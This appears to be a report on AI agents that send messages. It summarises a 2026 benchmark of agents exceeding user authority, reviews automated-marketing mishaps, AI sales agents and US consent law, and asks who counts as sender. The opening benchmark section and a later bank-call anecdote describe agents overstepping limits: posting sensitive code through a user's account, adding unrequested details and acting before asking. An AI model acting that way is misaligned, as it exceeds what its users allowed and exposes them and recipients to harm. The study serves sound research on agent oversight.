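In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill published a test of how often agents go beyond what their users have authorised. They started from 44 real cases in news reports, online forums, legal documents and research papers. For each case they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would exceed the user's permission. They expanded the cases into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The tasks cover ten areas, including office work, travel, finance and healthcare.

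One task asks an agent to find out why a program will not compile and to consult an online forum. In one run, the agent found the correct fix but also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The user had authorised it only to read the forum. Zhang and colleagues count this as both completing the task and exceeding the agent's authority.

The researchers tested four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) with a low and a high setting for how much the model reasons before acting. Each ran in three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The 6,864 runs used simulated accounts and services, so no real person received anything. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning in OpenAI's harness, at 10.5%, and highest for GLM 5.3 with the same settings, at 26.6%.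 More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at the low setting and 19.1% at the high one). Another AI model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on authority.

The researchers built the tasks from situations that had already led agents astray, so the 19.2% is not the rate at which assistants overstep in everyday tasks. They also removed anything that would have shown the agents the limit, so the test mostly measures whether agents can work out an unstated one. Yue had stated her limit, and agents might do better with an explicit rule, at least while it remains in their context. However, the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. They also limited runs to about five minutes and 35 turns, far less than an assistant like OpenClaw runs in normal use, and they did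 not test OpenClaw itself.

The paper gives no separate rate for sending messages, so it cannot show whether agents are more or less careful with email than with files. One of its examples shows why permission to send is only part of the problem. A performer asks an AI agent to send the dates of their shows to a booking agent. The AI agent sends the dates but adds the venues, cities, ticket tier and a short memo. The human checker thought this went beyond the request, while the AI judge considered it harmless context. A performer who had approved "email the booking agent" without seeing the text would not have known about the additions.

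In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a persuasive correspondent, than when someone had planted a malicious command (23.5% against 17.6%). Screening incoming mail for attacks would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. In another 91 pairs, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. More than a third of all oversteps came in tasks where overstepping would cause no direct harm, as with Stanton's innocuous email.

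The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, reasoning setting and harness. The agents finished the task within their authority in 75.7% of individual runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of cases. One successful run is therefore limited evidence that the next run of the same task will succeed.

Agents could contact a simulated user during the task. Those that did so before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have reduced overstepping, but the agents may also have asked more often in tasks where they were already less likely to overstep. The simulated user was also always available and never tired of questions. The agent contacted the user in 313 of the runs with an overstep, but in 214 of those it did so only after its first unauthorised action. If that action had been sending an email, the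 user would have heard about it too late to stop it.

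## Marketing automation that sent without a check

Companies were sending automated messages to millions of customers long before language models could write them. In marketing automation, staff give a program a list of recipients, some texts and rules for when to send them. The program then sends messages without anyone asking for each one. When a mass message goes wrong, many people see it and the company usually has to explain what happened, so it is easier to work out which check would have helped than in Boyd's or Stanton's case.

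### KFC's alert on the anniversary of Kristallnacht

On 9 November 2022, Germany's annual memorial day for Kristallnacht, KFC's German app sent customers a notification that named the memorial day and added "Treat yourself with more tender cheese on your crispy chicken", according to BBC's *KFC apologises after German Kristallnacht promotion*. Kristallnacht was a wave of Nazi-led attacks in November 1938 that killed more than 90 Jewish people and destroyed Jewish businesses and places of worship.

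In a statement issued the same day, KFC blamed a "semi-automated content creation process linked to calendars that include national observances" (ABC 17 News, *KFC Germany apologizes for advertising a Kristallnacht promotion*). Taylor (2022), in *KFC blames bot for chicken promotion*, describes a system that looked for holidays and other significant days and wrote marketing messages to match. KFC did not explain how the software composed the text, but a template with a blank for the name of the day would have been enough.

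A German reviewer would have recognised the date as the anniversary of Kristallnacht and questioned whether to promote chicken on it. According to KFC, the software worked from calendar entries. National observances include both celebrations and days of mourning, and a rule that turns every entry into a promotion treats them alike. Because the anniversary falls on the same date each year, KFC could have prevented this without reading any messages, by having someone go through the calendar once and remove the days of mourning.

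KFC had a review step, but it said in its statement that staff had not properly followed the "internal review process" and that a "non-approved notification" had gone out as a result. Somebody may have skipped the check, or the software may never have waited for it. Either way, the system could send a message that nobody had approved, so the review relied on staff following a procedure rather than on a gate that blocked unapproved messages.

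DW's *KFC 'very sorry' for Germany's Reichspogromnacht promotion* reports that, about an hour after the alert, the app sent an apology that attributed the message to "an error in our system". KFC also suspended its app communications while it examined the process. The suspension stopped harmless promotions too, but it was a sensible precaution because KFC had just learned that its review step could fail.

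### A test email and two wrong audiences

On 17 June 2021 the streaming service HBO Max sent some of its customers an email with the subject line "Integration Test Email #1". Programmers use integration tests to check that parts of a system work together. NextTV's *HBO Max Sends Test Email to Some Subs, Blames Intern* (2021) quotes the body of the email, which said that only integration tests used this template. According to the Washington Examiner (2021), the company tweeted about an hour later that it had mistakenly emailed part of its mailing list and that an intern was responsible. The text was fine for a test, and the safest fix would be to keep customers' addresses out of the test system so that an intern's mistake could reach only colleagues.

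On 14 May 2014, the photo-printing company Shutterfly sent an email congratulating people on their new babies and suggesting that they order birth announcements. Many of them had no new baby. HuffPost's *Shutterfly's Mass Email Goes Terribly, Terribly Wrong* (2014) reports that Shutterfly said it had meant to write to recent buyers of birth announcements but had used a larger list. The company did not say how many people received the email. Someone reviewing only the text would have assumed it was going to new parents and seen nothing wrong with it.

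Amazon's case looks similar, but its cause is less certain. On 19 September 2017, it emailed customers that someone had bought a gift from their baby registry. Some recipients had once set up a registry and others never had. One customer complained that Amazon should not send such notices to infertile women who had miscarried. Amazon blamed a "technical glitch" and gave no details. An analyst at eDataSource, a firm that tracks marketing emails, suggested to Digital Commerce 360 (2017) that someone might have selected the recipients with a database query that nobody double-checked, but he stressed that many other faults were possible. Whatever the fault was, a rule that checked each stated purchase against Amazon's own records before sending could have stopped most of these emails.

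The table gives a judgement on which checks would have caught each mistake.

| | Approving the text | Checking the recipient list | Sending to a small group first |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFC, 2022 | Yes | No, because app users were the intended audience | Probably, but the first group would still have seen the alert |
| HBO Max, 2021 | Only if the reviewer knew it was going to customers | Yes | Yes, at the cost of puzzling a few people |
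| Shutterfly, 2014 | No | Yes | Yes, if the group came from the list actually in use |
| Amazon, 2017 | No | Yes, if the list was the cause | Probably |

Sending to a small group first helps only if the sender waits for complaints before sending to everyone else. KFC and HBO Max responded publicly after about an hour, while Amazon took about six. The group also has to come from the actual mailing list. If Shutterfly had tested its email on a few customers known to be new parents, it would have found nothing wrong.

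Apologising afterwards is a poor substitute for any of these checks. eDataSource estimated that Amazon's first email went to 5.7 million people and that 38.5% of them opened it. Amazon sent its correction to about the same number, but only 30.8% opened it. By those estimates, at least 400,000 people opened the false news and never opened the correction.

### Approving a template and approving generated text

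KFC's customers all received the same sentence, so one person could have protected everyone who used the app by spending a few seconds reading it first. Templates extend this advantage because a company can approve the fixed words once and then send them for years with different names and products in the blanks. WhatsApp requires businesses to have templates approved for some messages. But approving a template does not ensure that each message is true. Amazon's wording was accurate only for customers whose friends had just bought them a gift.

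A language model can write a different text for every recipient, so there is no single text to approve. In *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, Agrawal (2026) surveys 28 papers and company reports on notifications and marketing messages. He describes templates as easy to audit, and warns that a model may invent a discount, give a wrong delivery time or claim that only one item is left when there are plenty. He recommends keeping templates for password resets, delivery confirmations and fraud warnings, which each convey one fact and gain little from fresh wording.

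Companies have a commercial reason to switch to generated text for promotions. The studies Agrawal reviewed report that it raised click rates by 8% to 14.5% compared with fixed templates, but by only 1% to 2.5% compared with well-developed personalised ones. He cautions that companies are more likely to publish their successes.

Mercari, a Japanese online marketplace, tested AI-written titles for marketing emails in an experiment with more than a million customers who had recently stopped using its app (Jobson, Shukla and colleagues, 2025, *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles*). Half received a template title, which named one recommended item and said that it and others were on sale. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the titles for the other half.

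Mercari staff reviewed three rounds of output, using a sample of 1,000 titles generated from past searches and items, rather than reading all half a million titles. They found unnatural Japanese, incomplete words and sensitive products, so the engineers revised the prompt and added a word filter. The legal team checked the prompt and judged from samples that inappropriate titles were unlikely. Mercari had therefore approved the prompt and the filter, but not the titles that customers would see. A fault that occurs in one title in 5,000 would probably not appear in a sample of 1,000, yet it would reach about 100 people in an experiment of this size.

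The filter matched words regardless of what the title meant. It flagged a title advertising wheeled carts for people in care, apparently because the product's Japanese name contains a slang word for "stupid". A filter like this would have stopped KFC's alert only if someone had put Kristallnacht on the list. The generated titles increased taps on the items in the emails by 24%, but they did not measurably raise the share of targeted customers who bought something.

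Amazon had reviewers read all 150,000 search advertisements that a model had written for 10,000 keywords, according to *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025). The reviewers rejected 2.79%, nearly half of those for being irrelevant and about 14% for making exaggerated claims. The paper also describes a simpler system that misread the keyword "Stanley Cup" and wrote about ice hockey, when the product in demand was a fashionable water bottle.

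The researchers then rechecked a sample of the reviewers' decisions and found that 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections were mistakes. The overall error rate was 3.71%, and they concluded that the reviews were trustworthy. That rate is low mainly because most of the advertisements were fine. If the same rates hold for all 150,000, the reviewers correctly stopped about 3,000 bad texts and let through about 4,400. The faults were mostly minor, and reviewers might be more alert to something offensive. Still, a company that has a person read every message should not assume that the person catches most of the errors.

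### AI sales agents

An AI sales agent looks for potential customers, writes each of them a different email and tries to arrange a meeting. Most of these are cold emails, sent to people the seller hasn't contacted before. Artisan, a San Francisco company, sells an agent named Ava. *Artisan launches Ava 2.0, the autonomous AI BDR built for enterprise* (Carmichael-Jack, 2026), the launch announcement, offers "approval gates wherever you want them", so the company using Ava decides whether anyone reads the emails before they go out.

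Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, Artisan's chief executive, has admitted that the pitches its early product wrote were full of hallucinations (false statements the model made up). AIM Research's *$25 Million Says You Shouldn’t Hire Humans* quotes him as saying "I just cringe in pain" about them. The admission is credible because it hurts the company, but he has a commercial interest in his further claim that stricter prompts have mostly fixed the problem.

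Recipients can describe the emails they get, but they can't always tell whether a person or an AI agent sent them. *Reader Mail* (Tanna, 2026), a software engineer's collection of recent emails that seem to be model-written, includes some that praise a blog post and then promote a product, and others that recite a long summary of Tanna's CV. An agent may have sent these by itself, or a salesperson may have pasted them from a chatbot. Either way, the praise makes them harder to recognize as mass mail than a form letter, because it suggests that a person read the post, and a recipient may feel obliged to answer.

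Buyers of sales agents may be paying partly for that. In a survey of 1,009 full-time workers, 63% said they reject pitches that look mass-sent (Rijo, 2026, *52% of professionals delete cold outreach unread, Firmable finds*). The exact figure deserves little weight because Firmable, which published the survey, sells sales data and has an interest in the subject.

Mistakes in individually written emails are also harder for the sender to notice. KFC heard about its alert quickly because many people received the same offensive sentence. If a sales agent invents a detail about one stranger's company, that stranger will probably delete the email without telling anyone. Reviewing these emails also takes far longer than reviewing a template, because the reviewer has to look up each recipient to catch invented details.

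LinkedIn, where many salespeople look for customers, has acted against automation in several ways, but the known cases do not involve checking sales emails. In March 2025, the company pages of Apollo.io and Seamless.ai, which make software for sales teams, disappeared from the site. MarTech's *Are more lead gen providers disappearing from LinkedIn?* (2025) links the disappearances to browser extensions both companies offered for copying LinkedIn data, apparently against its terms. Apollo.io said the removal did not disrupt its services, so its customers could presumably keep emailing people.

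LinkedIn has also banned the profile of Kyle Law, an AI agent that served as chief executive of a start-up, according to a *Wired* story excerpted in beSpacific's *My AI Agent ‘Cofounder’ Conquered LinkedIn. Then It Got Banned*. Kyle was part of an experiment in running a company with AI agents, not a sales product.

In July 2026 LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said that the site blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day and had prevented billions of other attempts at automation, such as mass posting, in about two months. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports these figures, which are the company's own. LinkedIn can block comments because they pass through its site, but it can't block a cold email that goes from the sender's mail provider to the recipient's, even if the agent found the recipient on LinkedIn.

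## Apps that sent invitations in their users' names

Some apps advertised themselves by contacting their users' friends. The software sent the messages, but they carried the user's name, and the user had often pressed a button at some point. This made it harder to say who the sender was than in the cases of KFC and Amazon, which never disputed that their mass messages were their own. US regulators and judges ruled on several of these invitation apps between 2014 and 2016. Language models could not run an email account then, but the rulings are the closest precedents for an agent that writes to its owner's contacts.

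### Three apps and one test

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires the recipient's consent for automated calls to mobile phones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which interprets the Act, counts text messages as calls. Whoever "makes" or "initiates" a call must comply, but neither the Act nor the FCC's rules define those words, so several app companies asked the FCC whether they or their users were making the calls.

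The FCC's *Notice of Multicircuit Petitions for Review* (2015) contains the agency's order on these apps, released on 10 July 2015. It also lists three petitions asking courts to review the order, all filed within four days. Later decisions may have changed the order's legal force, so its reasoning is the better guide for AI agents.

To decide who initiated a call, the FCC considers all the circumstances and asks who took the steps necessary to physically place it. It then asks whether anyone else was so involved that they should also count as having initiated it, given the purposes of the Act. A minor part in the chain of events is not enough. In an earlier ruling, the agency said a seller would be sufficiently involved if it gave a telemarketing firm specific and comprehensive instructions about the timing and manner of a call.

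A man sued the company behind Glide, a video-messaging app, after receiving a text stating that a Glide user had something to show him, with a link to Glide's website. He said that until late July 2013, Glide had automatically sent such texts to everyone in a user's address book unless the user opted out. Glide replied that its users decided whether, when and to whom to send invitations, and that they could now edit the suggested wording. The FCC found the evidence about Glide's current practice unclear and ruled only on the version in which Glide texted every contact with little or no obvious control by the user. It found that Glide was the sender of those texts because it took the physical steps to send them, or was at least so involved that it counted as having done so.

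TextMe, an app for texting and calling, also invited its users' friends to install it. A user had to tap "invite your friends", choose all or some of their contacts, and then tap another button to send. The FCC was concerned because TextMe wrote the invitation, and warned that TextMe might be liable to the extent that it controlled the content of an advertisement for its own app. But the agency concluded that the user was the sender, because the user's choices had effectively programmed TextMe's dialling system.

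YouMail could text an automatic reply to anyone who left a user a voicemail. The user decided in advance whether to send these replies, which groups of callers would get them, how the user's name would appear and whether to add a note. YouMail added a link to its website, where recipients could opt out of further replies. The FCC thought this addition too small to make YouMail the sender. The app sent texts only in response to calls and only to the caller, and the user controlled the recipients, the timing and most of the content.

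| | Who decided whether and when to send | Who chose the recipients | Who wrote the text | Sender, according to the FCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glide, as the man suing it described it | Glide | Glide, by using the whole address book | Glide | Glide |
| TextMe | The user | The user | TextMe | The user |
| YouMail | The user, through settings chosen in advance | The user, by choosing groups of callers | Mostly the user | The user |

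Glide and TextMe sent similar invitations for similar reasons, but the FCC reached opposite results because TextMe's users had tapped three times. The FCC gave more weight to who chose the recipients and the timing than to who wrote the message. This reasoning is open to criticism because a user who taps "invite" may never have read the advertisement sent in their name. The taps also do not protect the friend who receives the text. The FCC held separately that being in someone's contact list is not consent to automated texts from the apps that person installs.

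YouMail's users did not approve each reply, but the FCC accepted that a person can be the sender by choosing settings in advance. Those users could predict what a caller would receive. An owner who lets an AI agent answer incoming messages also sets a rule for who gets a reply, but does not know what the agent will write.

The order also deals with collect calls, which the recipient pays for. The person who dials the number makes the call, not the company that plays a recorded announcement while connecting it. If the company later texts the recipient a bill, that text is not part of the original call and needs the recipient's separate consent. LinkedIn's users also complained about follow-up messages, but in their case it was the users who had not consented.

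### LinkedIn's two reminders

In September 2013, LinkedIn users sued the company for emailing their contacts repeated invitations to join the site. Judge Koh (2014) went through the sign-up process screen by screen in *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*.

On a page headed "Grow your network on LinkedIn", LinkedIn asked new users for their email address and promised not to email anyone without permission. Gmail users then saw a request for access to their Google contacts, which they could allow or refuse. A later page, "Why not invite some people?", listed the contacts who had not yet joined LinkedIn, with every box already ticked. The page showed only ten names without scrolling, but it gave the total, which was 1,132 in the example before the court. The user could untick names, skip the step or click "Add to Network".

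Clicking that button sent each selected contact an email reading "I'd like to add you to my professional network", with the user's name below. LinkedIn sent a reminder a week later to anyone who had not joined, and another a week after that. According to the lawsuit, a user could stop the reminders only by finding each invitation in their account and withdrawing it.

The users relied on California's right of publicity, which lets people object when someone uses their name for commercial advantage without consent. The court therefore had to decide what the users had agreed to. It applied an objective standard, asking what a reasonable person would have understood from the screens rather than what these nine users understood.

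Koh held that the users had consented to the first email. LinkedIn had told them on the page that it would invite their contacts, stated how many it had selected and let them remove any or all. But none of the screens mentioned reminders. The earlier promise not to email anyone without permission might even have "actively led users astray". A reasonable user could have thought they were authorising one invitation and that LinkedIn would have to ask again before sending more.

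LinkedIn argued that the reminders did no additional harm because they were no different from the invitation. Koh disagreed, because the reminders went only to people who had not joined after an earlier email. These contacts might conclude that the user spammed people or could not take a hint, and their annoyance could harm the user personally or professionally. The potential harm was greater because Google automatically added people to a user's contacts when the user replied to them or forwarded them an email, so LinkedIn could pester people the user barely knew.

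The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that follows up on its own emails. People who have not answered are, on average, less interested than people the agent has not yet contacted, so each further message is more likely to annoy its recipient. An owner who approved the first message may not have accepted that risk.

LinkedIn next invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. It argued that users had supplied the substance of the reminders when they agreed to the invitation. The Northern District of California rejected this argument in its November 2014 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. The users alleged that LinkedIn had written and designed the reminders, given them no chance to edit the text, and alone decided how many to send and how often. If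 so, the court reasoned, LinkedIn was at least partly responsible for creating the reminders.

The users also quoted LinkedIn's former head of growth, who had said that in the early days people signed up after an average of about 3.2 emails. LinkedIn therefore had a strong commercial reason to keep sending emails, while any embarrassment fell on the user. One user complained that the site had twice sent invitations "on its own initiative" to people the user had to avoid for ethical reasons.

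The court dismissed the users' claim for the minimum damages available under a California statute, because those damages compensate for mental distress and the users had alleged only economic loss. Both orders decided only whether the case could continue, so the court assumed the users' allegations were true. The parties then settled without a ruling on whether LinkedIn had broken the law.

Koh (2016), in *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*, approved a $13 million settlement for about 20.8 million users, or roughly 62 cents each before legal fees. Faegre Drinker's *Proposed $13 Million Settlement in LinkedIn Privacy Case Awaits Court Approval* (2016) reported that only 550,000 of them had filed claims, with an expected payment of about $16 each. Of the 86 people who objected, 44 thought the case should never have been brought, and 11 thought the settlement was too small or otherwise inadequate.

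LinkedIn also changed its invitation page to tell users that it would send up to two reminders if someone did not respond. Users could withdraw an invitation, which stopped the reminders. These changes addressed the user's consent, but a contact who ignored the first email could still receive two more.

### An email with three senders

Power Ventures ran a website, Power.com, where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to each of the first 100 people who brought 100 new friends to the site. A user who clicked "Yes, I do!" let Power create an event, photo or status on their Facebook profile. In some cases, creating an event caused Facebook's software to email an invitation to the user's friends. These emails listed Facebook as the sender and were signed "The Facebook Team". More than 60,000 emails went out during the campaign,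 which lasted less than two months.

Facebook sued, partly under the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on commercial email. The Act bans materially misleading sender information, but a "from" line is not misleading if it accurately identifies any person who initiated the message. So the case depended partly on whether Facebook had initiated the emails it was suing over.

In *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.*, Judge Graber (2016) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that Power's users, Power and Facebook had all initiated the invitation emails. Under the CAN-SPAM Act, a person initiates an email by originating it, transmitting it or procuring someone else to do either, and several people can initiate the same email. The only exception is "routine conveyance". The users had gone beyond that by clicking a button, Power by using their Facebook data, and Facebook by designing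 the form email and causing it to go out. Facebook therefore lost its claim under the Act.

The FCC's test also allows more than one sender, but the agency named only one for each app. The Ninth Circuit's approach seems to suit AI agents better, because an owner, a software company and a platform may all contribute to a message. However, the court decided only whether the emails were misleading. It did not hold that all three senders would share the blame for an unlawful email, and its finding helped the company that had run the campaign.

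Facebook succeeded on a different claim. On 1 December 2008 it sent a letter demanding that Power stop, and it then blocked Power's internet address. Power switched to other addresses and carried on. The court held that after receiving the letter, Power accessed Facebook's computers without permission and so violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Graber amended the opinion in December 2016 without changing the overall results.

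The court compared clicking "Yes, I do!" to letting a friend log on to one's email account, so the click at first gave Power at least arguable permission. According to the law firm Severson's summary of the ruling, both Facebook and its users had to consent. An AI agent that sends messages through its owner's social network account may therefore also need the network's permission, at least once the network has explicitly told it to stop.

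### An agent told only to "grow my network"

Suppose a consultant gives an AI assistant access to her contacts and text messages, and types only "grow my network". The assistant picks 40 people, texts each one a different message, and follows up with those who don't answer.

Under the FCC's test, the sender must be a "person or entity", so naming the software would still leave the sender unidentified. The physical steps suggest that it is whoever operates the software. If the consultant runs OpenClaw on her own computer, she is the most likely sender. If a company runs the assistant on its servers, the company's equipment placed the texts, as TextMe's did, and who counts as the sender depends on how involved the consultant and the company each were.

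The model made the choices that the FCC used to tell a user's message from a company's. The consultant wanted somebody to contact people for her, which Glide's users had not asked for, according to the account that the FCC considered. But she could not have named any of the recipients, as a TextMe user could have done before tapping "send". Glide had decided in advance to invite everyone in the address book, whereas nobody at the assistant's company picked these 40 people or knew what the texts would contain.

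The consultant could reasonably be treated as the sender, because she set the goal and the texts promote her and not the assistant. The argument for treating the company as the sender is that it built and operates a system that turned three words into 40 texts, when it could have made the system ask first. That argument would be much stronger if the texts advertised the assistant, as Glide's invitations advertised Glide, or if the company had programmed the assistant to send follow-ups by default. The FCC also said that a platform might count as the sender if it knowingly let its clients use it for unlawful purposes, so a company that ignored warnings would be more likely to count as the sender.

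If specific and comprehensive instructions make someone the sender, as in the FCC's example of the seller, an owner who gives vague ones looks less responsible, even though vague instructions leave the agent more room to do harm. The FCC could reach such a seller another way, because it had already ruled that a seller can be liable under the ordinary law of agency for a telemarketing firm's unlawful calls, even if the seller did not initiate them. The app companies' petitions did not raise that kind of liability, and it is less clear how it would work when software replaces the telemarketing firm.

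Applying Koh's approach would mean asking what a reasonable person who typed "grow my network" would expect. LinkedIn had used almost the same words as a heading, but Koh did not treat that heading as consent to the invitations. She relied on the later page, where users could see that LinkedIn would invite their contacts, see how many, and remove names. The consultant has seen no such page. She would probably expect the assistant to approach some people in her field, but she has much less reason to expect it to send a third message to someone who ignored the first two.

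If the assistant had shown her the 40 names and she had pressed "send", her position would be close to a TextMe user's. If it had also shown her the texts and the planned follow-ups, she could hardly claim, as LinkedIn's users did, that she had agreed to only one message. If she had instead told it to answer people who text her, she would have chosen the recipients and timing, as a YouMail user does, but unlike that user she would not have chosen the words.

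If the assistant sent commercial emails instead of texts, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would make it easier to count both the consultant and the company as senders. She asked for the messages, and the company's system wrote them. The court said that Facebook had used "creative license" in designing its form email, but Facebook had fixed the wording in advance. It is uncertain whether a court would treat text that a model wrote for one recipient as the company's creative work. Even if it did, the ruling gives no method for dividing responsibility between her and the company.

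### Newer law on AI agents

In the opinion article *EqualAI CEO*, Vogel (2026), who heads an organisation that works on AI governance, reports that California law now prevents companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. This would weaken an explanation like iLands's that nobody had directed its agents' emails. Removing that defence does not settle whether the owner or the software company should answer for a message that both had a part in.

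Vogel also describes a proposal by Senators Hawley and Murphy to extend federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. That might cover an agent that breaks into a computer system, but it is unlikely to cover one that sends an unwanted invitation.

Vogel argues that there is still no agreement on what authorisation means when software acts for a person. In October 2026, large financial institutions reported that personal AI agents were operating inside online accounts, and that one had made an unauthorised call to a bank to file a complaint. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said the bank would not let in unvetted outside agents. David Sacks, a White House adviser, responded that people had shared their data willingly. In a similar dispute between Facebook and Power, the Ninth Circuit held that users' permission was not enough once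 Facebook had clearly refused.

EqualAI also took senior executives through a simulated crisis involving AI agents at a fictional company. The fictional company's records were not detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent had done, and its contracts with suppliers did not specify who was responsible for an agent's mistakes. Missing records would be a serious problem in a dispute over who sent a message, because the FCC's test depends on who chose the recipients, the timing and the words. If an owner said she never approved a text and the company behind the assistant said she did, they would both need a record of what she typed, what the assistant showed her and what she agreed to.

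## What email, text and call law asks of a first message and of a reply

Even when the sender is known, whether they were allowed to send a message usually depends on what the recipient had agreed to beforehand. US email law is opt-out, so a company may email an advertisement to a stranger without asking, provided it stops when the stranger objects. Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom mostly have opt-in rules, under which the sender needs consent before the first marketing message. US law also requires advance consent for many automated calls and texts.

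All of these laws make it easier to contact someone who has asked for something, but they differ in what a request permits and for how long. Legislators passed them before AI agents existed, but the consent rules apply to a company's messages whether an employee or a program wrote them.

### Commercial email in the United States

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 covers email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service, whether it goes to a business or a consumer. The sender doesn't need the recipient's consent before the first email. The email must have an accurate "from" line and subject line, make clear that it is an advertisement, give the sender's postal address and offer a working way to opt out. The sender must stop within ten business days of an opt-out.

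The Act has much lighter rules for transactional messages, such as receipts, product recalls and account notices. These mainly need accurate sender information. They don't need an opt-out, because a customer who buys something should still get the receipt.

A reply to an enquiry does not clearly belong to either group. If someone asks what a service costs, the answer promotes the service but does not confirm a transaction, because the person has not yet agreed to buy it. The request carries some weight under the Act, since a recipient can consent "at the recipient's own initiative", and an email sent with such consent does not need an advertisement label. Even with consent, a commercial email needs the postal address and the opt-out. A company whose agent answers enquiries would be safest including both in every reply that is not plainly a receipt or an account notice.

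The Federal Trade Commission can seek more than $50,000 for each unlawful email. State authorities and internet providers can also sue, but ordinary recipients cannot. The Act allows higher damages if a sender breaks its main rules and also uses software to guess addresses by trying many combinations of names, letters or numbers. An AI sales agent that tries every likely version of a person's name at a company's domain could fall under this provision.

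### Calls and texts in the United States

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) is stricter, but it covers fewer AI messages than people often assume. The FCC's draft order *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) defines a robocall as any call or text made with an autodialer, or any call that uses an artificial or prerecorded voice. Robocalls to mobile phones generally need the recipient's prior express consent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), that consent must be in writing if the message contains an advertisement, but oral consent is enough for an informational text.

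In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that equipment is an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers. An AI agent that picks a name from its owner's contacts doesn't use one, so it probably needs no consent under this part of the Act to text that contact, though it would need consent to call them in an artificial voice. The ruling would also make it easier for the companies behind Glide and TextMe to argue today that they had not used an autodialer.

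The national Do Not Call Registry fills part of this gap. A business may not make advertising calls to a mobile number on the list, even with a live human caller, unless it has written consent or an established business relationship. Under the FCC's rules, a purchase creates such a relationship for 18 months and an enquiry for three months. A person who contacts a business first therefore gives it a limited time to follow up, but can end it early by asking the business to stop.

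People who receive unlawful calls or texts can sue for $500 per violation without proving that they lost money, and a court may award up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. An agent that sent 500 unlawful texts could cost its owner $250,000 at the lower rate. Government fines are a weaker threat because the FCC cannot go to court to collect them. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency referred nine cases to the Department of Justice between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued collection in only two.

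### One text in answer to a request

Under a 2015 FCC order, a business can answer a texted request for information without first getting the person's written consent. For example, a store can text a coupon to a shopper who saw a sign and texted the word "discount". The reply must be a single text, go out immediately in response to a specific request, and contain only the information the shopper asked for.

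A fixed reply can easily meet these conditions, but a language model may add things nobody asked for, as the agent in Zhang and colleagues' test did with a performer's show dates. If an agent answers a question about the price of painting a room and adds that the firm also paints fences, it has gone beyond the request, even though the addition might seem helpful. A company could prevent this by giving the agent a reply template with a blank for the price.

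The FCC also allows some unrequested first messages. Banks may text or call a customer's mobile without prior consent to warn of possible fraud. They can send at most three messages per event over three days and must honour opt-outs immediately. Until recently, they could use only a number that the customer had given them. From 25 November 2026, they may also use numbers from certain other reliable sources, such as a spouse authorised on the account. The exemption works because its purpose is narrow and most customers would want the warning. A similar exemption would be hard to write for an agent that decides for itself what recipients would want to know.

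### AI voices

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the TCPA. The National Consumer Law Center's *Top Six TCPA/Robocall Developments in 2024/2025* explains that this had been in doubt for AI calls that sound human and respond to what the other person says. After the ruling, a caller cannot avoid the consent requirement by using a system that converses instead of playing a recording. The caller must also identify itself at the start and give a contact number, and a telemarketing call needs an automated way to opt out.

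The Telephone Consumer Protection Act covers calls made with an autodialer *or* an artificial voice, so an AI agent that speaks in an artificial voice needs consent even to phone one carefully chosen person. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a scam call in a cloned voice would not legally be a robocall unless the scammer also used an autodialer, but this seems to be a mistake.

The ruling followed robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice suggested that New Hampshire voters skip the 2024 primary. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty for failing to verify caller ID information, not for using an AI voice without consent.

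On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to loosen the rule by letting political organisations make unsolicited calls to mobiles in artificial voices. The group argued that such calls would help it reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, according to Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Rouzer (2026), writing for the National Consumer Law Center in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, argued that the calls would spread misinformation and deepfakes. The FCC invited comments, but a spokesperson said it had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

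### The proposal to disclose AI calls and texts

The February 2024 ruling requires consent to an artificial voice, but it does not require the caller to say that the voice is AI. A proposal by the FCC (2024) would have required callers to tell people, when asking for their consent, that they might receive AI-generated calls, and to disclose the use of AI again during each call. For autodialed texts, it would have required senders to disclose the possible use of AI only when asking for consent.

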